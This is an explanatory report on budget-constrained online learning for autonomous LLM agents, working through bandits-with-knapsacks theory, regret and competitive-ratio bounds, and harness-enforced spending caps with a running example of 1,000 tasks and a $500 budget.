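# Keeping autonomous agents within limits on spending, compute and permissions

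## What agents spend, and how a budgeted learner is judged

An autonomous agent is a computer program that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. Current agents run on large language models. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) writes that the model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text. When it requests a search, a file edit or a purchase, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop continues until a stopping condition is met.

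Each pass through an agent's loop uses resources, so the people who deploy agents limit how much money they can spend, how many calls they can make per minute and which files they can access. Working well within these limits is hard because nobody knows in advance how much a step will use or what it will achieve. Shops that set prices for a limited stock and advertisers who bid from a fixed budget faced the same problem long before language models existed. The branch of mathematics that studies it is called online learning under budgets, where "online" means that decisions are made one at a time, each before the next is known. Its theorems bound how much a decision-maker loses by not knowing the future and how far it can exceed a limit. Whether those guarantees apply to agents depends first on which resources agents use.

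### Money, metered calls and permissions

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's spending into an internal and an external budget. The internal budget covers the model's own reasoning and is measured mainly in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter model use. The external budget covers what the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, time and warehouse stock. For software work, *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) counts test runs, security scans, human review and rework as well as tokens.

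Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers for demanding reasoning and long agent tasks, costs eighty times as much, at $8 and $40. Each web search adds $0.01. In the page's worked example, an hour of coding with the mid-priced Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, of which $0.50 is for tokens and $0.08 is for running time.

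Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits on requests and tokens per minute, with an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. An agent that hits the limit has to wait, but can then continue with its allowance restored. Saving is less useful under a rate limit than under a money budget, because unspent money remains available while capacity that goes unused when the allowance is full is lost. The same tokens can also use up money and the rate allowance at different speeds. For example, input that the provider has stored from an earlier request still costs a little money, but it does not count towards Anthropic's default limit on input tokens. Some money limits also refill, but more slowly. Customers on Anthropic's Start tier can spend $500 in a calendar month, after which service pauses until the first of the next month unless they obtain a higher limit. *Bandits with Replenishable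 Knapsacks* (2023) develops theory for budgets that refill, and often states its bounds in terms of the budget per round plus the speed of replenishment.

A permission, meaning authority to carry out a given operation on a given resource, is not used up when an agent exercises it. An agent allowed to delete files in a folder may still do so after deleting ten thousand. A budget can therefore cover permissions only if somebody attaches a number to them, such as a maximum number of uses or an amount deducted for the harm each use could do. Bhati takes a step in that direction by treating autonomy as a "budgeted privilege" and setting it against a risk budget, which includes the expected impact of a failure, the security exposure and how reversible the action is. Unlike a dollar price, these figures are estimates.

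### The common model

The textbook version is that of Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and a multi-armed bandit is a choice among several of them whose payouts the gambler has to discover by playing. Add a limited purse and the problem becomes "bandits with knapsacks", after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size. With a single budget it goes like this:

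1. The operator fixes the number of rounds T (the horizon), the budget B and a list of options. A round is one decision: one task, one model call or one purchase. The per-round budget is ρ = B/T.
2. In round t the learner, which is whatever rule makes the decisions, picks an option a_t.
3. The learner sees the reward r_t and the cost c_t of that option, each a number between 0 and 1, and the cost comes off the budget.
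4. Play stops after round T, or as soon as the total cost passes B.

One option is to do nothing, which earns nothing and uses up only the round itself. Several of the proofs rely on this null action, because a learner without it might have to spend in every round.

Costs can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by dividing every cost, and the budget, by the most that a single round can cost. This assumes that the maximum is known, which is a real assumption for agents. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software repair tasks, four times each, and found that runs on the same task differed up to thirtyfold in tokens. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. An operator can impose a maximum by cutting off any run that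 passes a set number of tokens, but this will stop some runs that would have succeeded.

Agents usually use several resources at once. The model therefore measures the use of each resource separately and gives each its own budget, and play stops when total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Slivkins also counts time as a resource, with a budget of T and one unit used per round. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), which concerns agents that answer questions under a hard limit, similarly tracks how many tool calls and output tokens remain, updating both numbers after every step.

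When the budget runs out in Slivkins's version, the learner loses only the reward of the last round and keeps everything it earned earlier. Lin and colleagues count any run that passes its token cap as a failure. The first rule suits rounds that are separate tasks, since running out doesn't undo finished tasks, while the second suits rounds that are steps within one task, where running out halfway usually leaves no usable result.

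Treating each step of a task as a round also conflicts with an assumption in much of the theory, that the cost of an option doesn't depend on what the learner did earlier. In the agents that Bai and colleagues studied, the whole conversation goes back into the model at every step, so later steps tend to cost more than earlier ones. Pricing can increase the difference. On Anthropic's price list, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The theory probably fits better when each round is a whole task.

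### A thousand tasks and $500

Take an invented case. An operator has 1,000 similar tasks and $500, so T = 1,000, B = $500 and ρ = $0.50. For each task the agent may skip it, call a cheap model or call a strong one. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The dearest call costs $1, so the costs already lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows the prices but has to learn the success rates from results. (Slivkins has a close relative of this, in which a contractor with a fixed sum of money and a large number of similar tasks makes an offer to each worker who turns up, and wants as many tasks done as possible.)

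| Option | Cost per task | Chance of success | Tasks reached with this option alone | Average successes | Left of the $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | $0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | $500 |
| Cheap model | $0.20 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | $300 |
| Strong model | $1.00 | 90% | 500 | 450 | $0 |

An agent with $500 for 1,000 tasks can call a strong model at $1 a task or a cheap one at $0.20. If it always calls the strong model, it runs out of money after 500 tasks, with 450 successes. Using only the cheap model, it attempts every task but succeeds at 400 and leaves $300 unspent. A mixture of the two models does better than either alone, and the theory began with the problem of finding a good mixture without knowing the success rates.

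Both mistakes turn up in real evaluations. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) is a set of 304 tasks in which every action has a price. It is based on the argument that an agent that always uses the most expensive tool wastes money, while one that always uses the cheapest goes wrong when the cheap evidence is insufficient. The benchmark is easier than the invented case in one respect, because its tasks contain evidence about which tool they need, whereas the 1,000 tasks in the invented case look alike until someone pays for an attempt.

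### Benchmarks, regret and the rest

Whether 450 successes is a good result depends on the comparison. The benchmark is the strategy, chosen with hindsight, that a learner has to measure up to, and OPT stands for its total reward. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, weigh up three candidates:

- the best fixed option, which in the example is the strong model, with 450;
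- the best fixed distribution, which picks an option at random in every round with odds that never change;
- the best dynamic policy, which may switch options whenever it likes.

A fixed distribution over options can earn twice as much as the best single option. Slivkins gives an example with two options and two resources, where each option earns 1 per round and uses one unit of a different resource. With B units of each resource and 2B rounds, either option alone earns B, while alternating between them earns 2B. The fixed distribution is therefore the usual benchmark. Immorlica and colleagues consider the dynamic policy too strong a benchmark when conditions can change arbitrarily.

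Regret is the benchmark's total reward minus the learner's:

regret = OPT − E[REW]

Here E[REW] is the learner's total reward, averaged over chance. Measured against the best fixed option, always calling the cheap model has a regret of 450 − 400 = 50. Theorists care less about the size of the regret than about how it grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round, regret/T, shrinks to zero as T grows. A learner with a regret of √T loses about 32 successes over 1,000 tasks and about 316 over 100,000, so its loss per task falls from 3.2% to 0.3%. The always-cheap rule never learns, so it keeps losing 50 in every 1,000 as long as the budget grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

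The competitive ratio is the benchmark's total reward divided by the learner's:

competitive ratio = OPT / E[REW]

For the always-cheap rule, this ratio is 450/400 = 1.125. A ratio of 2 would mean the learner earned half as much as the benchmark. Bounding the ratio is a much weaker guarantee than sublinear regret, because any fixed ratio above 1 lets the loss grow in proportion to T. Theorists use it when sublinear regret is impossible.

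Both measures so far assume a hard limit, one that stops all further spending when the agent reaches it. A soft limit is one that the agent may exceed for a time at a measured cost, and it needs a score of its own. Constraint violation is the amount by which spending has exceeded a soft limit, summed over rounds:

violation = max(0, (c_1 − ρ) + (c_2 − ρ) + … + (c_T − ρ))

An agent that called the strong model for all 1,000 tasks would have a violation of 1,000 × $0.50 = $500. When violation is measured this way, a cheap round offsets an expensive one. Immorlica and colleagues point to related work in which the budget has to balance only by the final round, whereas bandits with knapsacks imposes it in every round. This is one reason the related work can achieve sublinear regret under conditions where they cannot.

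The difficulty of the learner's task also depends on the feedback it gets. With full feedback, it sees what every option a would have yielded, r_t(a) and c_t(a). Bandit feedback is limited to the results of the chosen option, r_t(a_t) and c_t(a_t). Slivkins illustrates full feedback with the stock market, where an investor who buys one share still sees how the prices of all the others changed. Agents mostly get bandit feedback. A failed call to the cheap model does not reveal whether the strong one would have succeeded, and calling the strong one to find out costs another dollar.

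Conditions are stochastic if the rewards and costs of each option come from one fixed distribution: (r_t(a), c_t(a)) ~ D_a for all t. They are adversarial if rewards and costs can follow any pattern, even one that an opponent sets. Slivkins separates oblivious adversaries, whose pattern does not depend on the learner's choices, from adaptive ones, whose pattern does. A provider that changes its prices mid-month would count as an adversary, and so would a queue of tasks that gets harder towards the end, because the early rounds are then a poor guide to the late ones. An agent whose long conversation history drives up its later costs faces an adaptive adversary, because those costs depend on its own earlier choices.

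### Enforcing a limit and pacing under it

The formal model assumes that the agent stops at $500, but in a deployed system somebody has to build that stop. The natural place for it is the harness or the provider's billing system, since the language model only requests actions. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets and built a strict version of the stop. Before each call, the program reserves a cautious estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the cap. Many existing tools check the cost only after the call, when the operator already owes the money.

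Enforcing a spending cap requires only simple code. In Khan's tests with a single agent, a four-line counter held the cap as well as a far more elaborate program that used the same cost estimates. Enforcement also doesn't improve how the money is spent. A perfect cap stops the always-strong agent at exactly $500, after 450 successes, and leaves the always-cheap agent with $300 unspent. Pacing is the separate job of controlling the rate of spending so that the budget lasts as long as intended. Regret and competitive ratio measure how well a learner paces its spending and chooses among its options, but they aren't evidence that a cap will hold. An algorithm with an excellent regret bound can still overspend if its cost readings are wrong, because the proof assumes they are correct.

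Bhati's proposed control layer for software agents makes the same division. Every plan must satisfy the security and policy rules, and the layer chooses whichever allowed plan has the highest expected value after costs.

The two jobs interfere with each other. Khan's default estimator sets aside four to six times what a call turns out to cost, so an agent with $3 left may be refused a $1 call. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand reduces the reservation to roughly the true cost, but adds an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

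## Spending under stable conditions: bandits with knapsacks, 2013 to 2018

Researchers had long studied particular cases of learning on a limited budget, such as a shop that tests prices while its stock runs down. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) brought these cases into one model and proved how well a learner can do in it. The model assumes stochastic conditions, so what a learner finds out about an option early on still holds later.

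### What a budget changes

A bad choice in an ordinary bandit problem wastes one round, but under a budget it also wastes money that later rounds need. For the operator with 1,000 tasks and $500, trying the strong model on 100 tasks costs $100, a fifth of the budget, whether or not the strong model turns out to be worth it. If costs are random, the learner doesn't know what a trial will cost before running it. Slivkins points out that the simplest method, which tries every option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the best, fails when the budget is too small.

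The budget also changes what the learner is looking for, from the best single option to the best mixture.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues illustrate this with a shop (the numbers here are invented for this report). Suppose it has 1,000 items and expects 10,000 customers. One customer in 100 would pay up to $1, and the rest would pay up to 10 cents. At 10 cents the shop sells its whole stock for $100. At $1 it sells only 100 items, also for $100. If it offers the low price to a random 9% of customers and the high price to everyone else, it sells about 900 items at 10 cents and 91 at $1, and takes in $181. The gap can be larger with more resources. Extending the earlier example of two alternating options to d options and d resources makes the mixture d times as good as any single option.

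### The best mixture

Finding the best mixture is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. Write x(a) for the share of rounds that go to option a, r(a) for its average reward and c(a) for its average cost:

maximise Σ x(a)·r(a)
subject to Σ x(a)·c(a) ≤ B/T, Σ x(a) = 1 and every x(a) ≥ 0

No strategy can earn a higher average reward per round than this answer. For any strategy, dividing the average number of times it uses each option by T gives shares that satisfy the constraints, because the strategy can't spend more than B. Its average reward per round is the weighted sum in the first line, calculated with those shares, so it can't exceed the maximum.

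In the running example, where the cheap model succeeds 40% of the time and the strong one 90%, calling the cheap model on everything uses $0.20 of the $0.50 available per task. Upgrading a task to the strong model costs another $0.80, so the remaining $0.30 pays for upgrades on 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% of tasks. The plan is therefore 375 strong calls and 625 cheap ones:

375 × 0.9 + 625 × 0.4 = 587.5 successes

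That is 31% more than the 450 from the strong model alone. An operator who picks the model at random for each task, with these odds, gets slightly less, because total spending varies by about $12 either way and the money sometimes runs out a few tasks early.

The best mixture never needs more options than there are resources, counting time as a resource. With one money budget, two options are enough, even if a provider sells ten models at ten prices.

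The figure of 587.5 is also an upper bound for strategies that adapt to how much money is left. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that the best such strategy can be computed efficiently, so they compare their algorithms with the linear program. A learner that comes close to 587.5 does nearly as well as the best adaptive strategy, even if that strategy is unknown.

### What a dollar is worth

Every linear program has a twin, its dual, which looks for prices instead of shares. Here there are two: the budget price λ, in successes per dollar, and a price μ for each of the 1,000 task slots. The dual makes the operator's whole endowment as cheap as possible, provided that no option earns more than the resources it uses are worth:

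minimise 500λ + 1,000μ
subject to 0.2λ + μ ≥ 0.4 (cheap model), λ + μ ≥ 0.9 (strong model) and λ, μ ≥ 0

Both constraints hold with equality at the best solution. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.8λ = 0.5, so λ = 0.625 and μ = 0.275. The endowment is worth 500 × 0.625 + 1,000 × 0.275 = 587.5, which equals the answer to the first program.

The prices give a second proof of the limit, the one Badanidiyuru and colleagues write out. A cheap call uses resources worth 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.275 = 0.4 and earns 0.4 on average. A strong call uses resources worth 0.9 and earns 0.9 on average. Skipping uses a task slot worth 0.275 and earns nothing. No choice earns more than the value of what it uses, so no strategy can average more than 587.5 successes from an endowment worth 587.5.

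An operator can use the same prices to judge a new model. A call at price p is worth making only if its chance of success is at least 0.275 + 0.625p. A mid-range model at $0.50 would need to succeed at least 58.75% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, the mixture of cheap and strong calls does better for the same money.

The price of 0.625 successes per dollar applies to small changes in the budget. For example, another $8 upgrades ten tasks and adds five successes. With less than $200, the operator can't afford even a cheap call on every task, and an extra dollar buys five cheap calls, which add two successes. Above $1,000, every task already gets the strong model, so more money adds no successes.

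### Learning the mixture while paying for it

All of this assumes known success rates. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, found a simple way to do without them. Their algorithm solves the same linear program before every round, using optimistic guesses:

1. For each option, take the average reward so far and add a margin for error. Take the average cost so far and subtract one. The margins shrink as the option is tried more often.
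2. Solve the linear program with these figures, after setting aside a small fraction of the budget as a reserve.
3. Draw an option at random, using the shares in the solution as odds.
4. Record the reward and the cost.
5. Stop after round T, or as soon as total spending passes B.

Optimism makes the learner explore without a separate testing phase. An option with few trials has a wide margin of error, which raises its optimistic estimate, so the learner tries it. If the option is poor, further trials lower the estimate.

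The reserve in step 2 offsets the overspending that optimistic cost estimates cause. In Agrawal and Devanur's proof, it is large enough that, with high probability, the money lasts until the final round. Step 5, not the reserve, is the cap, and it acts only after spending has passed B, so spending can exceed B by the cost of one round. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that the learner could instead rule out any choice that might exceed the budget, which changes each budget by at most one unit and hardly affects the regret.

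The constants in the proofs are a problem for anyone who wants to use the algorithm as written. Sankararaman and Slivkins (2020), in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis*, set the reserve, as a fraction of the budget, to

3·(√(K·log(KdT)/B) + K·log(KdT)²/B)

where K is the number of options and d the number of resources, including time. For the 1,000-task example, with K = 3 and d = 2, this comes to about 205% of the budget. Their theorems require at most 50%, which the example would reach only at about 8,800 tasks and $4,400. In practice an operator would choose a much smaller reserve and lose the proof.

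One of the two original 2013 algorithms avoids solving a linear program by keeping a running price for each resource, which it raises as the resource is used. In every round it picks the option with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to optimistic cost at the current prices. At the true prices from the example, this ratio is exactly 1 for both models and 0 for skipping, so the rule correctly chooses between the two models. Later algorithms rely more heavily on learning the prices as they go.

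### How much ignorance costs

For the price-based algorithm, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a regret of

OPT − E[REW] ≤ Õ(√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B))

where OPT is the reward of the best all-knowing strategy and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Agrawal and Devanur's algorithm has the same bound. The first term is the usual price of learning which options are good, and it appears in ordinary bandit problems too. The second comes from the budget. If the number of tasks and the budget both grow fourfold, the bound only doubles, so the possible loss per task halves.

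The full bound is O(√log(dT)) times the expression in brackets, plus O(K)·log(dT)·log(T). The table shows both versions for the running example at $0.50 per task, with K = 3, d = 2 and every hidden constant set to 1.

| Tasks | Budget | Best possible successes | Bound on loss, without logarithms | Bound on loss, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $25 | 29 | 20 (67%) | 96 (more than everything) |
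| 1,000 | $500 | 588 | 87 (15%) | 399 (68%) |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | 587,500 | 2,767 (0.5%) | 11,140 (1.9%) |

This guarantee is strong for a million tasks but practically useless for 50, where even the generous version guarantees only about 10 successes and always calling the cheap model would average 20. At 1,000 tasks, the learner is sure to beat the strong model alone if the logarithms are ignored, but it might do worse than the cheap one if they are included. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do far better on an easy problem. But an operator with a single short job should probably rely on success rates from earlier jobs instead of expecting the agent to learn them during the job.

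A cleverer algorithm wouldn't change this much, because Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any given K, B and OPT, every algorithm has a regret of at least

Ω(min(OPT, √(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B)))

on some problem with those values. The Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant". For the budget term, they use a problem in which every option always earns 1 and each round costs either one unit or nothing. One option is slightly cheaper on average. With a $500 budget, say that it costs $1 on 46% of calls and the others cost $1 on 50%. Telling these apart takes roughly a thousand tries of each, and $500 pays for only about a thousand calls in total. Agents face a similar difficulty because, as Bai and colleagues found, their token use varies widely even between runs on the same task. Small differences in average cost take a long time to show up in data like that.

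Variable costs also loosen the bound, because B in these formulas is measured in units of the most expensive possible round. If a strong call usually costs $1 but could cost $30, a $500 budget counts as fewer than 17 units, and the second term of the bound rises from 46 lost successes to 249. *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (Flajolet and Jaillet, 2015) warns of the same effect in its own bounds and recommends scaling costs down as little as possible. This effect is a reason to set a tight token cap on each call an agent makes.

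Total regret can also hide how the losses are spread across rounds. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that, when the budget grows in proportion to T, the optimistic algorithm's expected reward falls short of the best average by ε or more in at most about K/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each task belongs to a different customer, nearly all customers get an expected reward close to the best average. Some operators may not need the best average. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) counts only the shortfall below a set target, so a learner that reaches the target adds no regret if it stops looking for something better.

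### When tasks come with a description

In practice an agent can usually read a task before paying for an attempt. Suppose that half of the 1,000 tasks are visibly easy and half visibly hard, and that the cheap model solves 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is still 40%. The strong model solves 90% of both. The operator can give all 500 easy tasks to the cheap model for $100, spend the other $400 on strong calls for 400 hard tasks, and skip the last 100. The result is 400 + 360 = 760 successes, compared with 587.5 if the agent can't read the tasks first.

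Researchers call such descriptions contexts. Badanidiyuru and colleagues review the first extensions of the model to contexts in the 2017 revision of their paper. In one of these, from 2014, Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins compare the learner with the best policy on a given list, where a policy assigns an option to every possible context. Regret grows with the square root of T and only logarithmically with the length of the list, so the learner can consider many policies. The original algorithm was too slow to run, but Agrawal, Devanur and Li found an efficient one in 2016.

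Another extension assumes that rewards and costs depend linearly on numerical features of the task. In 2014, Agrawal and Devanur proved a result for features that stay the same. They also claimed a result for features that change from round to round but later retracted it, and in 2016 they published a new algorithm for the linear case. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) continues this work and likewise uses confidence sets for the unknown coefficients to control the loss.

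### When regret grows only logarithmically

In ordinary bandit problems with one clearly best option, a learner can do much better than √T. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million rounds, where √T is 1,000. Sankararaman and Slivkins worked out when the same is possible with a budget. Their version of the optimistic algorithm achieves it under two conditions:

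- there is only one limited resource besides time;
- the best mixture consists of a single option, possibly combined with skipping.

They show that if either condition fails, then for a wide range of problems, any given algorithm loses on the order of √T on some slightly altered version of the problem. The alteration shifts average rewards and costs by only about 1/√T.

In the running example, the second condition holds if the budget is below $200, where the best plan is to call the cheap model and skip the rest, or above $1,000, where the strong model can do everything. It fails at $500, because the best plan uses both models. An agent with both a token budget and a money budget fails the first condition. Sankararaman and Slivkins regard such failures as typical, but their algorithm doesn't require the operator to check the conditions in advance, and it keeps the general bound if they fail.

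The lower bounds rely on costs that vary at random, so they don't apply when costs are fixed. Sankararaman and Slivkins credit Wu and colleagues with reaching logarithmic regret in 2015 for a single budget with fixed costs, without requiring a single best option. The $500 example would qualify if every call cost exactly $0.20 or $1, but real calls vary in length and therefore in cost. Flajolet and Jaillet also proved logarithmic bounds in 2015, including for random costs under a time limit, but Sankararaman and Slivkins object that this result tacitly assumes a single best option and that the algorithm needs a number the learner wouldn't have.

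Flajolet and Jaillet had advertising auctions in mind. Conditions there stay stable only briefly, but a bidder makes many decisions per second, so theorems about large T suit that setting. Agents are much slower. At five minutes per task, one agent working without a break needs three and a half days for 1,000 tasks and nine and a half years for a million, and neither prices nor tasks are likely to stay the same for that long.

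## Why no rule can match hindsight when conditions change: 2018 and 2019

If the value of spending can change partway through a job, an agent has to decide how much money to keep without knowing whether the later tasks will be worth it. Immorlica and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under some adversarial patterns of rewards and costs, every learning rule has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Because no rule can guarantee sublinear regret, researchers have to settle for a competitive ratio.

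### Spend now or save for later

The simplest case in their paper has two options, doing nothing or spending one unit, and a budget of T/2. Take 1,000 tasks and $500 again, but with a single model that costs $1 a call. On each of the first 500 tasks, a call has a 50% chance of success. The remaining tasks are either all easy, so every call succeeds, or all impossible, so every call fails. The agent can't tell which until task 501.

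The benchmark is the best fixed distribution, which calls the model with the same probability on every task:

- If the later tasks are impossible, it is best to call the model every time. The money runs out after 500 tasks, with 250 successes (T/4).
- If the later tasks are easy, it is best to call the model on half of all tasks. That gives 125 successes from the first 250 calls and 250 from the rest, or 375 in total (3T/8).

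Now suppose the agent spends a share x of its budget on the first 500 tasks. It has 250x successes by then, and the remaining 500(1 − x) dollars bring either one success each or nothing. Its competitive ratios are

impossible: 250 / 250x = 1/x
easy: 375 / (250x + 500(1 − x)) = 3/(4 − 2x)

Spending more early lowers the first ratio and raises the second. They are equal when 4 − 2x = 3x, which gives x = 4/5 and makes both ratios 5/4. Any other choice of x makes one of them worse.

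| Spent on the first 500 tasks | Successes if the rest are impossible | Ratio | Successes if the rest are easy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | unlimited | 500 | 0.75 |
| $250 | 125 | 2 | 375 | 1 |
| $400 | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 1.25 |
| $500 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.5 |

Spending a random amount doesn't help, because only the average amount spent early affects the average result. To minimise its worst-case regret, an agent should spend $375 early, but it still falls 62.5 successes short of the best result in hindsight in both cases. The shortfall is T/16, so with a million tasks and $500,000 it is 62,500.

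Better information about the current task wouldn't help either. Immorlica and colleagues note that the bound still holds if the learner sees what every option would yield in the current round before it chooses. The learner lacks information about the future, and even a rough forecast would make this example easy to solve. If the later tasks are easy with probability q, a saved dollar brings q successes on average and a dollar spent now brings half a success, so the agent should save if q is above 50%. The adversarial model is pessimistic because it allows no such forecast.

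Researchers now call this the spend-or-save dilemma. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) cites it as the reason sublinear regret against the usual hindsight benchmark is unattainable in adversarial auctions. Like other recent work, the paper uses different benchmarks for which sublinear regret is attainable.

### Why the loss can grow with log T

The dilemma gets worse when the budget is small compared with the number of rounds. Immorlica and colleagues divide the rounds into T/B phases of B rounds each, so the budget can cover exactly one phase. Spending one unit earns B/T in the first phase, 2B/T in the second, and so on up to 1 in the last. But after some phase, which the learner doesn't know in advance, the rewards drop to zero for good.

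With $100 for 1,000 tasks, there are ten phases of 100 tasks. The success rate rises from 10% in the first phase to 100% in the last, unless it collapses before then. The best fixed distribution spreads the money evenly over the phases in which tasks can succeed. It averages 10 successes if only the first phase qualifies and 55 if all ten do.

The learner's best hedge is to make its ratio the same wherever the rewards stop. This means spending 1/(2j) times as much in phase j as in phase 1, for every phase after the first. In the example, that is $50.90 in the first phase, $12.73 in the second, $8.48 in the third and only $2.55 in the tenth. The learner averages 5.1 successes if the rewards stop after one phase and 28 if they never stop, which is about half the benchmark both times. For n = T/B phases, the ratio works out as

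½ · (1 + H(n)), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The ratio is 5/4 with two phases, as in the earlier example, 1.96 with ten and 4.24 with a thousand. It grows like half the natural logarithm of T/B, which is of order log T as long as the budget is at most T^c for some fixed c < 1. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the number of phases stays fixed and this argument gives only a constant. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) later showed that a constant ratio is achievable in that case.

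### Guessing how much there is to earn

Immorlica and colleagues also found an algorithm whose ratio is of order log T. It hands the choice of option to an ordinary bandit algorithm, one designed for adversarial rewards without a budget, and subtracts a charge of λ per unit spent from every reward. With a single money budget, the right price is λ = OPT/(2B), half of what the benchmark earns per dollar. Two cases show why:

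- If the money runs out, the agent has paid charges of λB = OPT/2. The bandit algorithm does almost as well as always doing nothing, which earns zero and pays zero, so its rewards must roughly cover those charges. It has earned about OPT/2 or more.
- If the money lasts, the bandit algorithm does almost as well, after charges, as the best fixed distribution. That distribution earns OPT and pays at most OPT/2, so the agent again earns about OPT/2 or more.

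The learner would thus achieve a ratio of about 2 if it knew OPT. Because it doesn't, the algorithm draws a random guess between √T and T, with each doubling equally likely. For 1,000 tasks, the range is 32 to 1,000, or about five doublings, so the guess has roughly a one in five chance of falling within the right one. The number of doublings grows logarithmically with T, which is why the ratio contains a logarithm. With one budget, the final ratio is ln T plus some lower-order losses.

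This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the guarantee is weak in practice. In the original example with a cheap and a strong model, the benchmark is 587.5 successes from 1,000 tasks. With every hidden constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees about 2 successes. For a million tasks and $500,000, it guarantees about 41,000, against a benchmark of 587,500. An operator with any reason to think conditions are fairly stable would do better with an algorithm built for stable conditions.

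The guarantee is also an average over guesses, so a single bad guess can still spoil a whole run. A second, more complicated algorithm in the same paper avoids this by updating its estimate of OPT after every round and restarting whenever the new estimate has outgrown the old one. Each restart gets only part of the budget, for example $25 out of $500 when there are 1,000 tasks. This algorithm achieves a ratio of the same order with high probability.

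With several budgets, both algorithms get worse in proportion to the number of resources, d. Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, cut this factor from d to log d and proved that no algorithm can improve on the order log d · log T. Their method combines all the budgets into one running measure of how much of the most depleted budget has been used. It then penalizes each option mostly for its use of the resources closest to running out.

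If OPT is known, Kesselheim and Singla's bound improves on the earlier one only for systems with about 90 or more budgets. Their bound is 20 ln d, where d is the number of budgets, and the earlier one is d + 1. An agent with separate limits on money, tokens and tool calls has d = 3, so the new bound is about 22 and the old one is 4. A platform that runs agents for hundreds of customers, each with a separate budget, could reach 90, and advertising exchanges, which Kesselheim and Singla had in mind, do.

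### Which strategy to compare with

All these ratios compare the learner with the best fixed distribution, which is a fairly modest benchmark. In the first example, when the later tasks are easy, a strategy that could change over time would save everything for them and get 500 successes instead of 375. Against that strategy, the learner's best worst-case ratio rises from 5/4 to 3/2.

With a small budget, a learner can't come close to the best changing strategy. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, divided into 500 blocks of 20, and a budget of $20. Every $1 call succeeds in one block and fails in all the others. The best strategy in hindsight spends the whole $20 in the good block and gets 20 successes. A learner has to pay $1 to test a block, so it can test at most 20 of the 500. It has at most a 4% chance of finding the good block and averages at most 0.8 successes, so the best strategy gets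 at least 25 times as many. Immorlica and colleagues prove that for T tasks and a budget B below √T, this ratio is at least T/B².

They use the same construction against learners that read task descriptions. If the description is just the task's number, "spend only on tasks 41 to 60" is a valid policy. A learner compared with the best such policy faces the same T/B² whenever the budget is below √T. So when conditions can change, guarantees for agents that read their tasks need a reasonably large budget.

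The best single option has the opposite problem as a benchmark. Immorlica and colleagues show that with K options, the ratio can be forced up to order K. But an agent that picks one option at random and sticks with it achieves a ratio of K on average, since it has a 1 in K chance of picking the best one. The benchmark therefore can't separate a learning algorithm from a blind pick, which makes it a poor measure of how well the algorithm learns.

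The best single option looks like a more useful benchmark when there is no deadline. In *Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack*, Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2018) let play continue until the money runs out and require every option to cost at least some minimum, so the learner can't wait without spending. For a budget B and K options, they report regret of order √(BK log K) against the best single option, even with adversarial rewards and costs.

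Their proof relies on the learner and the best option running out of money at nearly the same time. They do if all options cost the same, but a $500 budget lasts 500 rounds on a $1 option and 5,000 on a $0.10 option. Suppose the $1 option earns 0.5 per round for the first 500 rounds and nothing afterwards. The $0.10 option earns nothing for those 500 rounds, then either 1 per round or still nothing. The best single option earns 4,500 in the first case and 250 in the second, and the learner again faces the spend-or-save dilemma. In one of the two cases it must fall at least 236 short of the best option, and this loss grows in proportion to the budget if the phases are lengthened to match. It is probably safest to apply the result only where options have similar costs.

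### Seeing the offer before paying

Advertisers who bid from a fixed budget have better information than a bandit learner. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, studied a bidder in a long series of second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder knows what each advertising slot is worth to it before it bids. It doesn't know the highest competing bid, as *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020) points out, but the auction format makes up for this because the bid determines only whether the bidder wins, not the price. Bidding 60 cents therefore has the same result as seeing the price first and buying if it is 60 cents or less.

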